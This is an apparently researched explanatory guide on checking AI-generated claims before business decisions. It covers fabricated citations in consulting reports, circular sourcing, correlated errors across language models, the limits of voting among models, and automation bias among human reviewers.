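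A government could use a consultant's method without announcing it, so the lack of public evidence does not prove the claim false. GPTZero also found some evidence that PwC Australia had run surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023. The report's writer, or an AI tool, may have merged an old survey with a new product. GPTZero's review includes replies from the organisations concerned for the claims about UBS and TfL, but not for this one.

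PwC told the Financial Times that it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations" and had quality-control processes that staff should follow, according to Business Standard's *PwC reports riddled with AI-generated errors, fake citations*. PwC did not explain how the errors had got through. A new citation would support the Citizen Pulse claim only if it cited evidence that the four governments use the method.

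The evidence that PwC's staff used AI is stronger than in most of these cases. Kundu reports in *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* that one web address in a footnote contained the tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com". The tag suggests that someone copied the link from ChatGPT, but it does not show whether that person read the page or whether ChatGPT wrote the sentence that the footnote supports.

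GPTZero rejected 15 of 89 sources in a report on AI in African agriculture that the consulting firm Accenture wrote with researchers at a Madrid university. The cause is disputed. Accenture blamed human error and said there was "no evidence" of AI hallucination, according to TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, an article in the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS, notes that GPTZero does not claim to have proved that AI wrote the text.

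Accenture reported that Ghana ranked 47th and Uganda 74th in a 2023 index of how ready governments are for AI. The index's own report put them 141st and 132nd, according to Dagens PS, which credits GPTZero with finding the error. A company that used Accenture's figures to choose where to invest would be relying on wrong ranks whether a person or a model had supplied them. The cause still matters to Accenture, which has to prevent a repeat, and to an auditor who needs to know whether an AI model was the only support for a claim.

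### How often false citations reach publication

Researchers have counted false citations more carefully in academic papers than in company reports. Raconteur cites a study in The Lancet which found that AI-invented citations in biomedical papers became 12 times as frequent between 2023 and early 2026, when about one paper in 176 contained one. Raconteur also cites a study which found that 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, an online repository, were invented. That study counted 146,932 invented citations in major repositories in 2025.

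An analysis by Nature and Grounded AI, a British company that screens references for publishers, suggests that at least tens of thousands of publications from 2025 contain invalid references generated by AI. GPTZero checked 300 papers submitted to a leading AI conference and found at least one obviously invented citation in 50 of them, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, and most of the reviewers missed the false citations.

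These rates are hard to compare. The Lancet study counted papers with at least one invented citation, while the 2% figure is a share of citations. Medical journals usually review papers before publishing them, but authors can post drafts in a repository without review. Grounded AI and GPTZero also sell screening tools, so they benefit from high estimates.

The published counts cover only the false citations that remained in papers after whatever checking their authors did, so they don't measure how often a chatbot gives an analyst a false citation. They also cover mainly references that software can flag because no matching source exists. When the source is real, someone has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the claim. Such citations were the main problem at KPMG, where 14 of the 33 sources that GPTZero could identify didn't support the claims they were cited for. The published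 rates therefore probably understate the overall rate of source conflation.

False citations are also unlikely to be spread evenly across reports. Someone who lets an AI tool write one reference will often let it write the whole list, which would explain why 16 of the 27 citations in one EY report were suspect. If a reviewer finds one invented source in a consultant's report, it makes sense to check all the others before relying on any of them.

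### How a false claim comes back as confirmation

Circular sourcing occurs when copies of a claim seem to confirm it. Suppose the freezer company's press release announcing its acquisition includes the €1.8 billion market size. A trade website repeats the figure in an article. A year later, an analyst at another company asks a chatbot with web search how large the market is. The chatbot finds the press release and the article and answers €1.8 billion, with links to both.

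To be careful, the analyst asks a second chatbot, which finds the same two pages. She now has two chatbots and two published sources that give the same figure, but all four depend on one unchecked answer from the year before. The figure can also end up in the training data for later models. A model may then produce it without a link, which makes its origin even harder to find.

People were already repeating the consulting firms' claims before anyone used a chatbot to look for them. The Canberra Times referred to EY's report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers carried. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report and repeated some of its claims, including that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority.

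City AM presents that figure as a contradiction, because KPMG's survey of chief executives, published the same month, gave 71%. But the wording differs, as KPMG's 71% was for executives who considered AI "a top investment priority". An executive can have several top priorities but only one that ranks above the rest. GPTZero allowed that there might be a plausible explanation. City AM left that caveat out, so even an article about bad sourcing can drop a qualification from the work it summarises.

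City AM also reports that ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, now cite claims from KPMG's report. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, writes that the two present the fabricated case studies as real. Both articles rely on GPTZero, so the three count as one source for these claims. GPTZero's evidence is a screenshot of one conversation with each chatbot. It does not report how many times it asked, or how often the chatbots gave correct answers. The screenshots support the claim that both chatbots have drawn on the report, but not that they do so regularly.

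GPTZero also asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Anthropic's chatbot Claude how long companies take on average to detect loyalty fraud, and all three cited EY's report. The web may hold only a handful of pages on such a narrow question, so a bad report may be the first result, whereas on a subject with thousands of good sources it would be one result among many. Many critical claims in board papers are similarly narrow, such as the size of the European market for laboratory freezers.

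Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls the repeated errors "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder. They can outlast the original report. KPMG and EY took their reports down, but the figures stayed in any newspaper articles, clients' slides or board papers that had already used them. An analyst who follows a link to the missing report may assume that the firm reorganised its website and not realise that it withdrew the report.

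### Three questions to ask of a citation

A reviewer can find all of these faults by asking three questions in order:

1. Does the source exist? The reviewer searches for the exact title on the publisher's site or in a library catalogue, and uses a web archive if the link is dead.
2. Does the source contain the claim? She opens it, finds the passage, and compares the number, unit, date and subject with those in the decision paper.
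3. Where did the source's author get the claim? She follows its references back until she reaches whoever measured, counted or decided the thing in question, or until the trail ends.

This order saves time because searching for a title takes a minute, while tracing a figure to its origin can take a day. If nobody can find the source, the reviewer doesn't need to check further. But a reviewer who stops after finding the title would approve KPMG's claim about UBS. She would also approve PwC's figure of 13 million charging points unless she opened the energy agency's outlook and compared the numbers.

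The origin of a claim matters even when the cited page exists and contains it. According to Kundu, PwC described an AI project at the bank JPMorgan as a real-world success, and its only source was a blog post by a teenager with 280 followers. The reviewer would need to find out how the teenager knew about the project. For EY's 72%, she would find that both trails lead to one survey, so she should count them as one source and note that it dates from 2017.

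Someone tracing a claim to its origin needs to know where to stop. For a market size, the stopping point might be customs data, company accounts or a survey with a published method. The checker can then judge whether the method was good enough for the decision. When a claim concerns what another organisation does, the quickest check is often to ask that organisation, as the Financial Times did with UBS. This work is slow, so it makes sense to reserve it for critical claims.

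A claim that fails one of these questions may still be true. PwC wrote three times in one report that human error causes 90% of road accidents. According to Kundu, it cited a different study in two of those places and no source in the third. GPTZero's own analyst still accepted that the data was not fake. A failed check is a reason to look for better evidence, and to remove the claim from the decision paper if there is none.

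At the freezer company, the €1.8 billion figure would have passed the first two questions, because all three cited documents exist and contain it. A reviewer would have traced it back to the chatbot only by asking the third question.

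## Why different models make the same mistakes

A reviewer who traces the €1.8 billion figure back to a chatbot still has to check whether it is right. The easiest way is to put the question to a second chatbot from another developer. Matching answers will reassure the finance director, but they are good evidence only if the two models rarely give the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They used two public leaderboards on which many models had answered the same multiple-choice exam questions. Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often both had chosen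 the same wrong option.

When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, against about 13% for random choice.

The more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining errors matched, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A finance director who consults the two best chatbots will see fewer errors than with two mediocre ones, but a larger proportion of those errors will be shared. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will be recorded as making the same mistake.

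A firm that pays two vendors may still be relying on much the same model, because different brand names don't guarantee different models. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the software company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

### Where shared errors come from

Developers train different models on much of the same public web, so a mistake that many websites repeat can end up in all of the models. Chatbots with web search can also take a figure from the same page when they answer, and that page may have copied the figure from an earlier chatbot.

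Models can also lack the same information. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, probably because the ruling was too recent for the training data. At most one model correctly answered each of two questions about a government resolution. The prompt had left out the resolution's text, and asking more models would not have supplied it.

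Similar designs and training methods may add to the overlap. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, sharing a developer raised the rate at which they gave the same wrong answer by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base design raised it by about 8. Both effects are small next to the 42% average, so most matches occur between models with no obvious connection.

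Some of the habits that models share have nothing to do with facts. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than chance predicts, with correlations as high as 0.35. Perhaps the models tended to pick a letter that appeared in the string. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that shared knowledge can't fully explain shared answers.

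In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested whether the later stages of training cause models to make the same mistakes. They gave three open models, which anyone can download, extra training that rewards preferred answers. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The question remains open because the experiment was small and commercial developers do far more training of this kind.

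Finally, some questions have an attractive wrong answer. Many people think Pennsylvania's capital is Philadelphia, rather than Harrisburg, because Philadelphia is the state's most famous city. Models make similar errors. When they got a Colombian law question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They were especially likely to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they picked a specific, plausible option instead. For the freezer market, the attractive wrong answer might be a widely quoted figure for all medical refrigeration.

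### Counting sources by their errors

The effective number of sources puts a figure on this overlap. The formula is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n_eff is the effective number, n is the actual number of sources and ρ, the Greek letter rho, is the average correlation between the errors of two sources. A correlation of 0 means that an error by one source tells you nothing about whether the other is wrong. A correlation of 1 means that they are always wrong together.

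The formula comes from comparing the variance of two averages. Suppose each source's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors spread. The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m, which shrinks as m grows. If n errors correlate at ρ, their average has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is larger than for n independent errors because shared errors don't cancel. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

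Ten sources count as ten when ρ is 0 but only as one when ρ is 1, as with the three copies of the freezer figure. Between these extremes, adding sources soon stops helping because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. If models' errors correlate at 0.2, even a thousand models count as fewer than five independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues applied the formula to AI judges, models that read two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. They made ten judges by giving each of five open models two different styles of instruction. On 1,133 pairs of answers where the better one was already known, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206. The formula's denominator is then 1 + 9 × 0.206, or 2.85, and ten divided by 2.85 is about 3.5. If all ten judges agreed, their agreement would provide about as much evidence as that of three or four independent judges.

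Errors overlapped more among leading commercial models. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer, on 400 pairs. Each model was right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

Wrong labels could have inflated the 0.56 correlation. Hossain and colleagues checked for this with the ten open judges by flipping up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But wrong labels matter more for judges that rarely make mistakes. If half of the leading models' 8% error rate came from wrong labels and their real errors were independent, the labels alone would produce a correlation of nearly 0.5.

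The effective number measures independence, not accuracy. On the same 400 pairs, the ten open judges were equivalent to 3.75 independent ones, but their majority vote was right only 60% of the time, partly because ties counted as errors. The three leading models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their vote was right 93% of the time. A firm should prefer the three leading models, although their vote was only about one percentage point more accurate than the three models were on average.

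### What two matching answers are worth

Correlation between models' errors changes the value of a second opinion. For example, suppose two models each get 10% of a set of questions wrong and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong, their errors are independent, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of questions, so they give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. They therefore agree on 81.6% of questions, and 0.6 / 81.6, or about 0.7%, of the answers they agree on are wrong.

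If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each model's error rate and ρ is the correlation. With p at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which is 3.3% of all questions. Both are right on 100 − 10 − 10 + 5.5 = 85.5% of questions, where adding 5.5 corrects for subtracting the joint errors twice. The models therefore agree on 88.8% of questions, and about 3.7% of those agreed answers are wrong (3.3 / 88.8).

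| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 855 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 6 | 33 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 22 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 0.7% | 3.7% |

All three inputs are assumptions. The 10% error rate is a round number. The 60% is Kim and colleagues' average for HELM, where only three wrong answers were possible, so two models might match less often on an open question. The correlation of 0.5 lies between Hossain and colleagues' 0.56 and the 0.47 that Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found between models from different developers.

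Under these assumptions, a second model still helps, cutting the chance of error from 10% to 3.7%. But anyone who assumes the models err independently will estimate the remaining risk at about a fifth of its true level. The gap in percentage points grows when a decision depends on several claims. If two models agree on all ten critical claims in a board paper, and errors on different claims are unrelated, the chance that at least one claim is false is about 7% if the models err independently and about 32% if their errors are correlated.

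### When a vote fails to beat one model

Some products poll many models, or the same model many times. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether this makes answers more truthful. They asked five open models yes-or-no questions from four sets, covering general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. Each model answered every question 25 times, which gave 125 votes per question. They combined the votes in five ways, including a simple majority and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence.

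No method consistently beat a single answer, even though sampling one model 25 times costs 25 times as much. The gains varied by model. On general facts, polling one OpenAI model repeatedly raised its accuracy from 74% to 80%, while a larger model from the same family stayed at 80%. On the forecasting questions, every method did about as well as tossing a coin.

The study was too small to rule out modest gains. Three of its question sets had 100 questions and the expert set had only 35, so even on the larger sets, an accuracy of 80% could be off by about eight points in either direction. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators had screened out questions that leading models could answer, so any vote among models will tend to look bad on them. All five models were open, and the leading commercial models might behave differently.

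The evidence against asking the same model again is stronger. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues raised the setting that controls how random a model's output is from 0.7 to 1.0, the most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. If an analyst asks one chatbot the same question five times and gets €1.8 billion each time, the repetition shows that the chatbot is consistent but doesn't confirm the figure.

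On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. The 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them, so Manrique and colleagues go too far when they conclude that majority voting does not help. A law firm that knew Gemini was the best at Colombian law should have used it alone, but a firm that didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

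At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but random guessing would give about the same result. Each question had four options, so if 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Manrique and colleagues also use the 98.4% figure to claim that the models collectively know the answers, but it is no evidence of hidden knowledge that a better voting method could recover.

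### Where several models do better

Liu, an independent researcher, got a more favourable result with what he calls a jury. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the jury's answer was the most common one. Liu compared this with taking the most common of 12 answers from one model. To make the comparison fair, both methods had to choose from the same 12 answers.

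The jury chose better on all seven tests. It raised accuracy from 65% to 73% on 674 olympiad mathematics problems. On 30 problems from a hard school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 37% to 57%, though that is a difference of only six answers. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was under three percentage points and could have been due to chance.

Liu also looked at the problems on which all four models agreed. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the models agreed 85% of the time and were right in 99.5% of those cases. On the 198 science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time. Liu's figures imply that the models agreed on about 26 of these questions and were all wrong on six. In some of these cases, every model had applied the same textbook convention, such as giving a quantity in its usual unit when the question called for another. On a broad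 test of knowledge with ten options per question, unanimous answers were right 70.2% of the time.

Subject matter explains much of the gap between Liu's results and those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. Models that make different mistakes on a mathematics problem rarely reach the same wrong number because there are so many possible wrong answers, whereas models that get a yes-or-no question wrong all give the same answer. Liu accepts that a jury cannot detect an error that all its members share, and that it doesn't outperform its best member when the members' abilities are very unequal.

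Combining numerical estimates from different models can also help, because errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the weight of people, the weight of small objects and the price of Amazon products from photographs. The median, or middle, of the three guesses was on average closer to the truth than 68% of individual guesses. In one example, two models guessed a person's weight too low and the third guessed too high, so the median was closer to the truth than the lowest guess. Taking repeated guesses from a single model added little.

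But when Talebirad and colleagues gave the models each product's title as well as its photograph, the average error of the combined price estimate fell from 88% to 45%, which is still large for a valuation. An analyst with limited time will often do better to find one relevant fact for the chatbot than to consult two more chatbots.

Shared mistakes are harder to measure in forecasts. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. He describes the three as "a single oracle with noise". However, his measure tends to produce high correlations even when forecasts are unrelated. It subtracts the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, from each model's forecast, so the models' errors on a question all include the same outcome. If half the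 events happened, two programs that independently picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors correlated at 0.75. Spiro's figure is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistaken beliefs.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that the method of combining forecasts makes a large difference. The study collected probabilities from 15 models and tested ways of combining them on 94 questions settled after all the models' training had ended. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Plain averaging scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A formula that had learned how much weight to give each model scored 0.241, and a small neural network that had learned the same task scored 0.264, both better than every individual model.

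The best formula gave the most weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, even when those models weren't very accurate. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The weights were learned from 160 earlier questions with known outcomes, which few firms have for the claims in their board papers. Even so, the best score was only slightly better than always answering 50%.

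### Using a second model well

A second model helps most on questions that can be answered wrongly in many ways and don't depend on a hard-to-find fact, such as calculations, computer code and spreadsheet logic. Liu compared how programs written by different models behaved on the same inputs. When all the programs behaved identically, they passed later tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't. A second model helps least with recent events, obscure facts, common misconceptions and yes-or-no judgements.

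A market size could belong in either group. If both chatbots look for a published estimate, they may find the same one, and a match then adds almost no evidence. If each calculates its own estimate from the number of laboratories, the freezers in each and the price of a freezer, their errors are more likely to differ. The reviewer can ask for this kind of calculation and check each assumption. Two separate estimates would rarely both come to €1.8 billion growing at 9%, so identical figures suggest a common source.

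A reviewer who shows a second model the first answer and asks whether it is correct is using that model as a judge. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' exam answers. Judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, so they overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company. Asking a model to mark its own work was no better. In Liu's tests, having a model score its own 12 answers and choosing the highest-scoring one usually gave worse results than taking its most common answer. The reviewer should instead put the original question to the second model in a fresh conversation and compare the answers herself.

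Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement. In the worked example with correlated errors, the models disagree on 112 of the 1,000 questions (90 plus 22), and the first model is wrong on 67 of them. A disagreement therefore raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 10% to about 60%. The reviewer needs outside evidence because neither model is right in 22 of the 112 cases, so choosing the more convincing answer, or asking a third model to break the tie, can still leave the firm with a false claim.

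A firm could use this to decide where to focus its checking. If its staff investigated only the 112 disagreements, they would find 67 of the first model's 100 errors. They would miss the other 33 because the second model made the same mistakes. That may be acceptable for background material in an eighty-page paper. A critical claim, such as the market size behind a €140 million purchase, needs an independent check even when the models agree, and the right check depends on the claim.

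Two chatbots can also disagree without either being wrong. They may give different market sizes because one included service contracts and the other did not. The reviewer still learns from the comparison that the question was ambiguous, which was not apparent from the analyst's single answer of €1.8 billion.

### When many firms ask the same model

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan argued in 2021 that firms can be worse off as a group when they all use the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaced. Suppose two companies hire from the same pool of applicants. If both use the same ranking, the company that chooses second has to take the next applicant on the list, and any mistake in the ranking affects both companies. If each company makes its own ranking, the second may find a good applicant whom the first overlooked. Each company still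 has a reason to adopt the more accurate algorithm, because the harm from sharing it falls on the other company.

Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. Kim and colleagues simulated it by having 20 models rate the fit between real résumés and job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms each picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the twentieth power). If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none.

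Using a variety of models therefore removed much of the effect, but not all of it. Some of the 20% were probably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful recruiters working separately would have turned them down too. The worrying cases are the suitable applicants whom every model underrated for the same reason.

Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who also worked on the study with Kim, had earlier argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. The firms still hire about the same number of people, but because they favour the same applicants, those applicants receive several offers and can take the job they like best. Kleinberg and Raghavan were mainly concerned with the quality of the firms' decisions, so both arguments can be right.

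The same problem could arise in an acquisition. Suppose three companies bid for the freezer maker, and each has asked a chatbot how big the market is. If the chatbots all overstate it, all three companies will bid too much. Each board will see its rivals' bids as confirmation of the price, although all the bids are based on the same error. A firm that checks its own figure avoids overpaying, but it may lose the auction to one that didn't. A single firm that relies on one model for many decisions faces a similar risk, which belongs in its risk register.

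Researchers have little direct evidence that AI models are already making people's judgements more alike. Spiro looked for such evidence on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. He used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The group forecasts moved towards what AI models would have predicted, but they were also moving towards the truth. Once he allowed for that, he found no clear sign of AI influence.

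Spiro acknowledges that his test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. He also notes that Metaculus attracts skilled forecasters, who had much better scores than the models and little reason to copy them. The timing also weakens the test, because his later forecasts start in February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and few people could have built it into their work.

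## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Organisations usually deal with unverified output by having a person approve it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But a signature shows only that somebody approved a paper. How much protection the review gives depends on the reviewer's catch rate (the share of errors she notices) and on what happens after she notices one. At the freezer company, the strategy team, the deal team and the directors all handled the €1.8 billion figure, and any of them could have questioned it.

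### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias involves discounting evidence against a tool's answer, which distinguishes it from ordinary trust in the tool. An analyst who accepts a spreadsheet's arithmetic because it has always been right is relying on a good record. Suppose instead that the chatbot estimates the European market for laboratory freezers at €1.8 billion. The finance director has read a competitor's accounts and knows that the competitor sells €300 million of these freezers a year and claims a third of the market, which implies a total of €900 million. If she still accepts the chatbot's figure because an AI tool produced it, she is showing automation bias.

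When nothing contradicts the AI's answer, the reviewer still has to decide whether to check it. On average, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than *p* × *c* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *c* is the chance that the check would reveal this, and *L* is the loss from acting on the false claim. With *p* at 5% and *c* at 80%, a day's work costing €1,000 is worthwhile if the loss would exceed €25,000. A reviewer can therefore sensibly skip the check on a chatbot's suggestion for a conference venue, but it would be reckless not to check the market size behind a €140 million purchase.

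People's reliance on AI also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many approval systems discourage correction in the same way, because approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

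### Experiments with professionals

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, each with an AI rating. The researchers had made 12 of the ratings wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment is better evidence of how wrong ratings can affect reviewers than of how often they do, because few firms would keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

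Bad advice from people can do similar harm. In another experiment in the same paper, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy under either label, so marking a claim as AI-written may not be enough to make a reviewer resist it.

Pathologists did better than the radiologists, but they still lost more correct answers than they gained after seeing AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38. The paper gives the rate of automation bias as about 7% (38 of 560), but the 560 include assessments where the AI was right, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must have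 been higher. Time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned a right answer, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to hurry. The other four all used experts on tasks from their own jobs, and the studies that did find the bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A finance director who will have to answer for an acquisition may therefore review more carefully than the typical participant. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise and a realistic task don't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors reliably.

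Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group ran the experiment closest to corporate paperwork. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* reports that they gave managers in finance and human resources five documents with built-in errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The finance managers reviewed budgets, and the human resources managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in each field got the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had written them, another that a human employee named Alex had, and a third that an "AI employee" named Alex-3 had. Among the 813 managers with usable responses, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

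Among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, error detection was about 16% lower with the "AI employee" than with the AI tool, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. This subgroup was about 23% of the sample, or roughly 60 managers for each of the three versions. The public part of the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), does not mention this comparison, although the unpublished analysis plan may. The result appeared in one subgroup after the main comparison found no difference, so it could be due to chance and needs repeating.

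BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) states that managers identified 18% fewer errors when the AI was "framed as an employee", but does not mention the subgroup or the null overall result. Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article, *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also omits both. Someone preparing a board paper on AI oversight could cite the two articles as separate confirmations without realising that they publicise the same experiment and leave out its main finding.

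Managers in the subgroup who reviewed the "AI employee's" work were also more likely to ask for another review. Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, described this to Rogelberg as "passing the buck". Even in the control group, Krass reports, 98% asked for another review when it was free and 45% when it had a cost.

Adding a second reviewer can make the first less careful. If two people working separately each catch half of the errors, together they catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and their individual catch rates fall to 30%, together they catch 51%, about the same as one reviewer at the original rate.

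### Why rare errors get through

If a reviewer reads 20 AI answers a day and one in a hundred contains a serious error, she will come across an error about once a week. If she misses half of them, she will catch one about every two weeks, or one in every 200 answers. Almost everything she reads in between will suggest to her that careful reading is a waste of time, and nobody will tell her about the errors she missed.

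Reviewers can miss rare errors even before experience has taught them that errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. The students were told beforehand what proportion was cancerous and got no feedback during the main test. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average. They missed a smaller share as the proportion rose, so expecting few cancerous cells was enough to make them overlook some.

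Calling doubtful cells harmless is partly reasonable. If nine in ten cells are harmless, a doubtful one probably is too, so calling it harmless will reduce the total number of mistakes. But reducing the total is the wrong aim when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as it would in cancer screening or a large acquisition.

Adding reviewers did not help either. At 10% prevalence, Epping and colleagues found that the majority view of seven students had a higher miss rate than a single student. A majority vote can lower detection when each reviewer misses more than half of errors. If three reviewers each have an independent 49% chance of spotting an error, the chance that at least two spot it is 48.5%. A firm could instead hold the paper whenever any one of them objects, which would catch 87% of errors in the same example. The real figure would be lower, since people who expect few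 errors tend to miss the same ones. The rule would also produce more false alarms, but these are usually worth accepting for a critical claim.

Reviewers often don't realise that they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic programming skills use an AI coding agent on six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests did not reveal. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Confidence was nearly as high when they missed the fault as when they fixed it, so a reviewer's confidence was almost no evidence that the code was correct.

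Skill in the subject mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent faults and beginners fixed 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. If the same holds for board papers, the best reviewer of a freezer forecast is someone who knows the freezer trade, even if they have never used a chatbot.

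In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. Participants who met a silent fault straight after such a failure fixed it half the time (12 of 24). When one correct task came in between, they fixed only one in 11. The second figure comes from six people, and when Dissanayake and colleagues compared all silent faults before a visible failure with all those after it, the catch rates were almost equal. The finding suggests that a visible failure makes people careful only briefly, but a larger experiment could easily overturn it.

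### Five times the drafts, the same review hours

Suppose AI raises a team's output from 20 drafts a week to 100, while its reviewers still have 40 hours in total. Review time per draft falls from two hours to 24 minutes. If checking one critical claim against its source takes half an hour, a reviewer who used to check four claims in a draft no longer has time to check even one. She can still read and sign the draft, so the approval records look the same as before.

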